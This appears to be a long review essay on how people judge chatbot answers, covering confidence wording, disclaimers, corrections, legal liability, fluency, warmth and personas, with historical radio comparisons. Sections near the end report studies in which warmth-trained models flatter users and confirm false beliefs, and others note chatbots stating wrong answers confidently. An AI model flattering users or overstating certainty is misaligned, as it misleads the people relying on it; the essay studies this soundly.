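Like lessons in spotting misinformation, hedging every answer can do more harm than good when most of what people read is true. A chatbot that is usually right should therefore hedge only where it is more likely to be wrong.

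People respond strongly to small differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people would rely on an answer 4 percent of the time if it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements, and the order of similar phrases could be due to chance. The gap between the extremes is far too big to be luck. A chatbot that overstates its certainty will mislead people who rely on its wording.

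Chatbots have often given wrong answers without expressing doubt. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify the sources. ChatGPT got 134 wrong but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Newer models that decline to answer when they lack the information give readers a clearer signal of uncertainty.

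### The model's confidence and the reader's

Language models contain better information about their errors than their wording conveys. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference in GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They then showed people the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

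If confidence is informative, a randomly chosen right answer should usually have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would achieve this 50 percent of the time. The models' internal probabilities achieved it 75 to 78 percent of the time, but people's ratings did so only 59 to 60 percent of the time.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right much more often than they were. This was partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent of all the questions right. Someone who had found chatbots reliable on easier questions would expect a higher score.

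In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Participants saw long explanations, short ones or just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with just the statement, a difference that could be due to chance.

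Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two matched, such as those where a model with low confidence had written "I am not sure". For these answers, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. No one used a chatbot that worked this way, so this is only evidence of what matched wording could do.

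Better calibrated trust did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They followed the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 percent. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can then find a better one. These people had no expertise in the subjects and no other source to consult, whereas people in the car experiment who doubted a number could ask for it again.

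### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

The easiest device to add is a general warning. ChatGPT has long displayed one near its text box that it can make mistakes. In 2024 Luise Metzger and her colleagues tested such warnings with 594 people who saw a conversation with a mock chatbot. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot might give wrong information had no effect on their trust in it. An authoritative writing style raised their trust, and people who trusted the chatbot more were also more persuaded by it.

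*A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) reports a Norwegian survey experiment about ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia. The experiment also found that reminding people of ChatGPT's own warning about incorrect answers had no measurable effect on their trust in ChatGPT. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

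The explanation in Li and Aral's experiment was also partly a warning. After a longer passage about the strengths of AI search, it listed limitations, including bias and misreading of sources. On average it did not change trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because the strengths were the part they hadn't heard before.

One reason for these results may be that people already know chatbots make mistakes. A notice that appears with every answer doesn't help them identify which ones are wrong, so even if it did lower trust, it would lower trust in correct answers too.

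Labels that only identify text or pictures as AI-generated have the same limitation, and people don't react to them consistently. China has required such labels since September 2025. Before that rule took effect, Chen, Lai and colleagues showed 60 high-school students in Henan province replies from AI accounts and news posts with AI-generated pictures (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026). A simple label raised trust in the replies but lowered trust in the news posts. The label was the same on all the news posts, although half were true and half false. With about 20 students in each group, the result is tentative.

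### Correcting an answer that only one person saw

Newspapers correct few of their mistakes, but each correction concerns a story that every reader could have seen. The correction can reach people who believed the original, and critics can compare later stories with it. On Wikipedia, one reader's correction fixes the page for all later readers.

A chatbot's answer is usually private. If a user points out a mistake, the chatbot may give a better answer, but only in that conversation. Someone else who asks the same question later may get the original error, a different error or the right answer. People who received the error earlier don't find out, and outsiders can't count them. It is also hard to build a public track record, because a critic who reports a bad answer may be unable to reproduce it.

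Companies learn from complaints, and can collect users' ratings, retrain a model or block answers on a subject. After *The Guardian* reported on dangerous health advice in January 2026, Google removed its AI summaries for some searches about liver tests. Google also seems to have been cautious about some subjects from early on. When Li and Aral ran thousands of real queries in late 2024, AI answers appeared for 51 percent of health queries but only 1 percent of those mentioning COVID-19. Blocking answers protects even readers who would never have checked them, but it also removes good answers and doesn't help people who have already read a bad one.

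Public complaints work best when someone has kept a copy of the error. In December 2024 an Apple feature that summarised phone notifications falsely reported, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and the next month Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

The false headline could have damaged the BBC as well as Apple. In audience research the BBC published in October 2025, people who saw errors in AI summaries of news blamed news organisations as well as AI companies, even when the AI had introduced the error. This weakens one of the ways reputation keeps sources honest. If readers punish a newspaper for a chatbot's mistake, the newspaper loses trust it may have deserved, and the chatbot company has less reason to improve.

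### Who is liable?

Courts can make companies pay for a chatbot's false answers, as they can make newspapers pay for libel. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had booked a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after buying his ticket. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct rule, which didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that he could have read the rule there. The tribunal replied that he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

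The decision fits research showing that very few people open links. But the case was unusually simple because the chatbot represented the company that sold the ticket. General chatbots answer questions about other people and businesses, and American courts have mostly considered these chatbots' mistakes as possible defamation.

The first such case to reach a decision on its merits went in OpenAI's favour. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, but in May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled against him, partly because ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits and Riehl hadn't believed the claim. She also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

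That reasoning is sound for a reader who knew better. It would be more worrying if courts applied it to readers who believed a false answer, because companies could then escape liability by displaying a notice that, according to the experiments, hardly changes how much people trust them.

Other cases involve answers that reached a wider audience. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company said the claim was false and had driven away customers. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. Grok had made the claim in a public post on the social network X, so Campact could easily show what Grok had said.

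Defamation law protects the people and companies an answer names, but not a reader who missed a deadline or took the wrong dose because she believed it. She would need some other legal claim, and if the error appeared in a search summary she didn't save, she might be unable to prove what the summary said.

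## How a conversational and friendly manner affects judgement

Everyone who reads a chatbot's answer takes in its manner, even if they ignore its links and warnings. Chatbots write clearly, reply conversationally, often sound friendly, and tailor their answers to the person asking. These features can occur separately, and each could weaken a different check, though critics tend to group them together as "fluent and personal".

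Ease of reading could distort how people judge plausibility, if they take a smooth sentence as a sign that its content makes sense. It also makes style an unreliable basis for judging a text, as Magnus argued. Printed encyclopedias could be easy to read too, but readers couldn't have a conversation with them.

The dialogue format may discourage cross-checking. People normally assume that the other party in a conversation is trying to tell the truth, and asking the chatbot about a doubt is quicker than finding an independent source.

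A chatbot's warmth, meaning its friendliness and expressed feeling, affects how people judge its authority. Friendliness is some evidence that a person means well, but a friendly doctor can still prescribe the wrong dose.

Fitting answers to the user makes cross-checking harder in another way. An answer that depends on what the user already thinks isn't an independent opinion, and it may be one that nobody else has seen.

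### Why clear statements seem truer

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in a message "processing fluency". In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or harder to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the harder ones. They seem to have mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth.

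People also tend to find a statement truer when they have seen or heard it before. This illusory truth effect may arise partly because repeated statements are easier to understand. Relying on this ease is often sensible, since familiar statements are more likely to be true than unfamiliar ones. Ease is a less useful guide to truth when a writer can make every statement equally clear.

There is less evidence that clear writing makes people believe chatbots. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's clearer prose didn't make readers trust it more. But the texts contained no major mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether clear prose makes readers more likely to accept a false claim.

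### Voices on the radio

Radio brought a human voice into people's homes long before chatbots. On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a play based on H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, much of it in the form of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. In *The Invasion from Mars*, Cantril (1940) studied why some listeners believed it. He and his team interviewed 135 people and already knew that about 100 of them had been upset.

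Cantril sorted listeners by what they had done to check the story. Some had noticed something impossible in the story itself, such as how quickly the army arrived. Others had tried another station or the newspaper's radio listings and learned that it was a play. A third group had checked but remained convinced, and the rest had not tried to check. According to *Invasion From Mars*, a later summary of the study, those who did not try were the most frightened. Checking might have calmed them, or they may have been too frightened to check.

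Some listeners tried to check the programme and still believed it. One looked out of the window, saw a street full of cars and concluded that people were fleeing. Another saw no cars and concluded that the Martians had destroyed the roads. People who consulted a neighbour sometimes got no independent evidence, because the neighbour had heard the same programme and was frightened too.

Time's *Radio*, an article about Cantril's book, reported his view that "critical ability" might have alerted everyone that the play was fiction, and that some children had this ability. This explanation is nearly circular, since the people he credited with critical ability were largely those who had realized the play was fiction.

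Cantril estimated that at least a million listeners were frightened, which historians now doubt. His figure relied on a poll taken weeks later, after newspapers had filled their front pages with stories of panic. In 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed to a ratings survey from the night of the broadcast, in which only about 2 percent of households said they were listening to the play. They argued that newspapers had reason to exaggerate because they were losing advertising to radio. Cantril's interviews can't show how common panic was, because he sought out people who had been upset, but they are still useful for understanding how people's checks fail.

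The play relied on the authority of news bulletins, whereas the singer Kate Smith relied on her own personality. On 21 September 1943 she spoke on CBS radio 65 times in about 18 hours, asking Americans to buy war bonds, and listeners pledged about $39 million. For *Mass Persuasion* (1946), the sociologist Robert Merton and his colleagues interviewed 100 people who had heard her. Many felt that she had been speaking to them personally. They also took the marathon as proof that she was sincere, because they thought she wouldn't go through such a day for a cause she didn't believe in.

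Merton worried about speakers who imitate personal concern to influence people. He called the result "pseudo-Gemeinschaft", a false sense of community. Smith's listeners had some evidence that she was sincere, because an insincere person might not have spent 18 hours at a microphone. A chatbot can be warm in every answer without extra effort, so its warmth isn't evidence of sincerity. Even in Smith's case, sincerity was a reason to think she was honest, but it didn't show that she knew much about bonds.

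### The same words as a page, a chat or a voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants read short answers on a page like Wikipedia's, while others watched a video of a chatbot typing out the same words or heard a voice assistant speak them.

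Half the answers each person received were accurate. The rest contained errors, some of which a reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing them.

Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. In both experiments, their ratings of accurate and faulty answers differed less when they heard the answers than when they read them on a page, so the voice made them less discerning. The typed chat had this effect only in the second experiment. In the first, its difference from the page could easily have been chance. Whether the answers carried the names of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia or no brand made no difference.

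Anderl and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted each kind of source in general, and encyclopedias came first. Yet the same people tended to find a text more credible when it seemed to come from a chatbot or a voice assistant. General trust in a source evidently differs from belief in a particular text, which may help explain how experiments can keep finding over-reliance on chatbots when only a fifth of people tell pollsters they trust news from them.

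Participants found the chat and the page about equally easy to follow and the voice harder, but they believed the voice at least as much as the chat, so ease of processing doesn't explain the result. They felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when the answer came as a chat or a voice than as a page, and people who felt this more strongly gave higher credibility ratings. The researchers didn't vary that feeling independently, so they can't say whether it caused the higher ratings.

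Alternatively, errors may be easier to spot on a static page. A reader can see the whole page, go at her own speed and reread when two sentences seem to conflict. Someone watching a video has to follow the speed of the typing, and a listener may hear each sentence only once. In that case, the chat format would not itself be more persuasive, and showing the finished text all at once might remove most of the problem.

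Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, provide some evidence against this explanation, because they used still images throughout. They showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false claim promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other stated that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5:

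| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no detectable difference to how credible people found the true claims, but they found the false ones more credible in a chat than in an article, and more credible still in a forum post. AI generation therefore can't be the whole explanation for the difference. The result also fits Huschens and colleagues' finding that layout didn't matter when every text was accurate.

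However, the formats differed in more than dialogue. The article had a photograph, and the forum post came from a username that suggested medical expertise. The researchers also dropped 49 people who couldn't correctly identify the format afterwards, which may have made the remaining groups less alike. The study used only two false claims, so the result may partly reflect peculiarities of those claims. People probably do judge some false statements less critically in a conversation, but nobody has yet isolated which part of the conversation causes this.

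### A friendly chatbot that is wrong half the time

Participants in those studies only looked at or listened to answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people question a chatbot and search the web. Each person got six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Every question came with a prepared chatbot answer, and each person saw three right and three wrong in random order. For the mirror question, the chatbot suggested either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants.

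About half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. The warm chatbot's answers kept the facts and links from the neutral version but were rewritten with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the subject further. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other tool. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

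Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for every question, 63 never opened any, and 54 checked only some answers. People were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on checking.

Participants who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to consult other sources. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an existing attitude that influences checking, but they measured it after the task. Some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

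Participants also checked unusually often compared with the rates recorded among users of Wikipedia and Google's AI summaries. The page displayed a search button, and participants were paid to answer and had agreed to let researchers track their browsing. Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1 percent of the ordinary pages they opened.

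All this searching had no detectable effect on accuracy, partly because Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who searched would often have found the same mistake again. Such questions are a hard test of web searching, but a realistic one for subjects where many websites repeat an error.

### What the warm manner changed

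When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version about doubled the odds that a person would choose its answer. Someone who would have agreed with a neutral chatbot 40 percent of the time would agree with a warm one about 57 percent of the time. But the true effect could be anything from almost no increase to nearly four times the odds.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, warmth seemed to make people more willing to accept what the chatbot told them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030). But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large, at about 1.9 times the odds of agreement, and only just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057), so the results don't show that warmth affects the two differently. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, as their hypothesis required, the effect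 on agreement was not significant.

They also found no significant effect of warmth on accuracy, even for the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so people could agree with the chatbot more without becoming less accurate, by switching from another wrong option to the chatbot's wrong one. Across all six questions, extra agreement with right answers could also have offset extra agreement with wrong ones. The chatbot was right only half the time in this study. If a friendly manner makes people accept more of whatever a chatbot says, it would do less harm, and might even help, when most answers are right.

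Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided what to trust. Four counted it against the chatbot and three in its favour. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influenced people subconsciously, which is possible, but people may also have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning. The neutral chatbot also seemed fairly warm, at 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so the experiment compared two degrees of friendliness.

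### Does knowing about chatbots help?

Yazan and colleagues also measured what they call chatbot literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven items related to AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about 50 percent higher odds of finding the right answer. When it was right, literacy made no detectable difference, so people with higher scores didn't seem to be rejecting everything the chatbot said.

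They weren't detectably more likely to check, either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literate users are better at evaluating what they find. This would fit research on lateral reading, where students were quicker to learn to open other sites than to interpret them. But people rated their own familiarity with AI, and those who know about it may differ in other ways that help with difficult questions.

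Experience with chatbots may not be enough to make people doubt their false claims. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no significant relation between how often people used language models, or how much they said they knew about them, and how credible they found false claims in the ChatGPT format. Participants couldn't look anything up, however, so experience and knowledge had less chance to help.

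In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they knew the topic agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers and got fewer of those questions right. The wrong answers were common misconceptions, so they may have seemed familiar.

### Warmer models can make more mistakes

Yazan and colleagues held the facts constant and changed only the manner. But a company that makes a chatbot friendlier may also change the content of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content, and then trained each model further on the rewrites.

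They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average, from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is much higher than these averages.)

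The difference in errors between the warm models and the originals grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they think it is London. The tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the cost of accuracy is called sycophancy. When users expressed sadness, whether or not they also stated a false belief, the difference was 11.9 points.

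Further training can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but the average effect fell only to 7 points after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had weaker and less consistent effects.

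The five models are old, and the largest companies use more elaborate training, which could reward warmth and accuracy together. The results therefore show that warmth can make a chatbot less accurate, but not that it always will. They probably apply best to small companies that build companion apps by retraining an existing model in a similar way. But large companies have had similar trouble, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering.

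Sycophancy makes a chatbot's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose half the beliefs a user mentions are true, and the chatbot confirms all the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. Out of 100 beliefs, it confirms 50 true ones and 10 false ones, so its confirmations are right 83 percent of the time. If training the chatbot to be warmer raised the share of false beliefs it confirms by 11 percentage points, to 31 percent, it would agree with the user more often, but its confirmations would be right only 76 percent of the time.

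Users may not penalise a chatbot for sycophancy. In 2025 Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 people, in which participants rated sycophantic responses as better and trusted the model that gave them more. Someone who judges a chatbot's track record by how often it agrees with her will tend to overrate a sycophantic one. She can partly protect herself by asking questions without revealing what answer she expects.

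### Personas and tailored answers

Companies can also give a chatbot a persona, a consistent character such as an expert or a friend. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared a friendly persona, which used humour and emojis, with a scientific one, which used statistics and technical terms. Fifty-seven people read one of two prepared conversations about coffee and heart health. Each conversation contained three answers, one with a factual error, and linked to pages with the correct information.

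The persona had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they got right, how much they trusted it or how satisfied they were. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a sizeable effect. The scientific persona may also have seemed more expert but less friendly, and these two differences may have offset each other.

Degachi and colleagues found that participants given the friendly persona viewed source pages more often. But 38 of the 57 participants clicked no links, and four viewed source pages more than 20 times each, so a few people could account for the difference. The statistical method assumed much less variation between people than this, which probably made the result look more certain than it was.

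Fitting an answer to the user's question can be useful, and people like it. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 Americans who used Google every day, most of whom also used ChatGPT every day. Personalised responses were the most common reason for preferring ChatGPT, among both its daily users and the rest. Daily ChatGPT users were also more willing to prefer it for being humanlike "despite incorrect or misleading information", averaging 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the others. Agreeing with such a statement in a survey doesn't show that people would knowingly accept a wrong answer about something that mattered to them.

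Tailoring arguments to the individual seems to add little to a chatbot's power to persuade. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues reported on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring increased the change in opinion by less than one percentage point on average. The models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments measured political opinions, not beliefs about facts, but they suggest that a large amount of apparent evidence is a bigger danger than a message designed for one person.

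### Asking the chatbot to defend itself

Readers can also ask a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, why an answer is true, what the evidence is and what a critic would reply. In the car-search experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, asking again often saved people from a mistake.

Conversation can make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, and some were not given its hygiene grade. They were more likely to mention the grade when a speaker withheld it in conversation than when a Yelp-style listing omitted it. A pause in the conversation made them even more likely to mention it. People expect an answer when they ask a question, so they notice an evasion more readily than a gap in a listing.

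The best evidence that dialogue can improve judgement comes from people with firmly held false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their reasons in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A general article could not have answered each person's reasons. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, and a fact-checker found almost all of a sample of its claims true. The experiment therefore shows what dialogue can do when a chatbot is accurate and doesn't just tell users what they want to hear.

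A chatbot's explanations are less helpful when its answer is wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and others, in which people checked claims using either explanations from ChatGPT or passages from Wikipedia. People with ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanation was wrong. A chatbot can produce a convincing reason for a false claim as readily as for a true one. Objecting to an answer is also an unreliable way to check it, because a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer even when the first one was right.

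In the 2026 experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were somewhat more likely to be right on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. This is only a correlation, but it compares each person with themselves, so it can't just be that careful people send more messages. People who habitually consulted other AI tools were also more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. It may simply be that more capable searchers tend to have this habit.

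The people who trusted chatbots most were the most likely to ask this one follow-up questions and the least likely to check other sources. A follow-up question can reveal a mistake, but if the chatbot took its answer from a bad web page, it may well cite the same page as proof.
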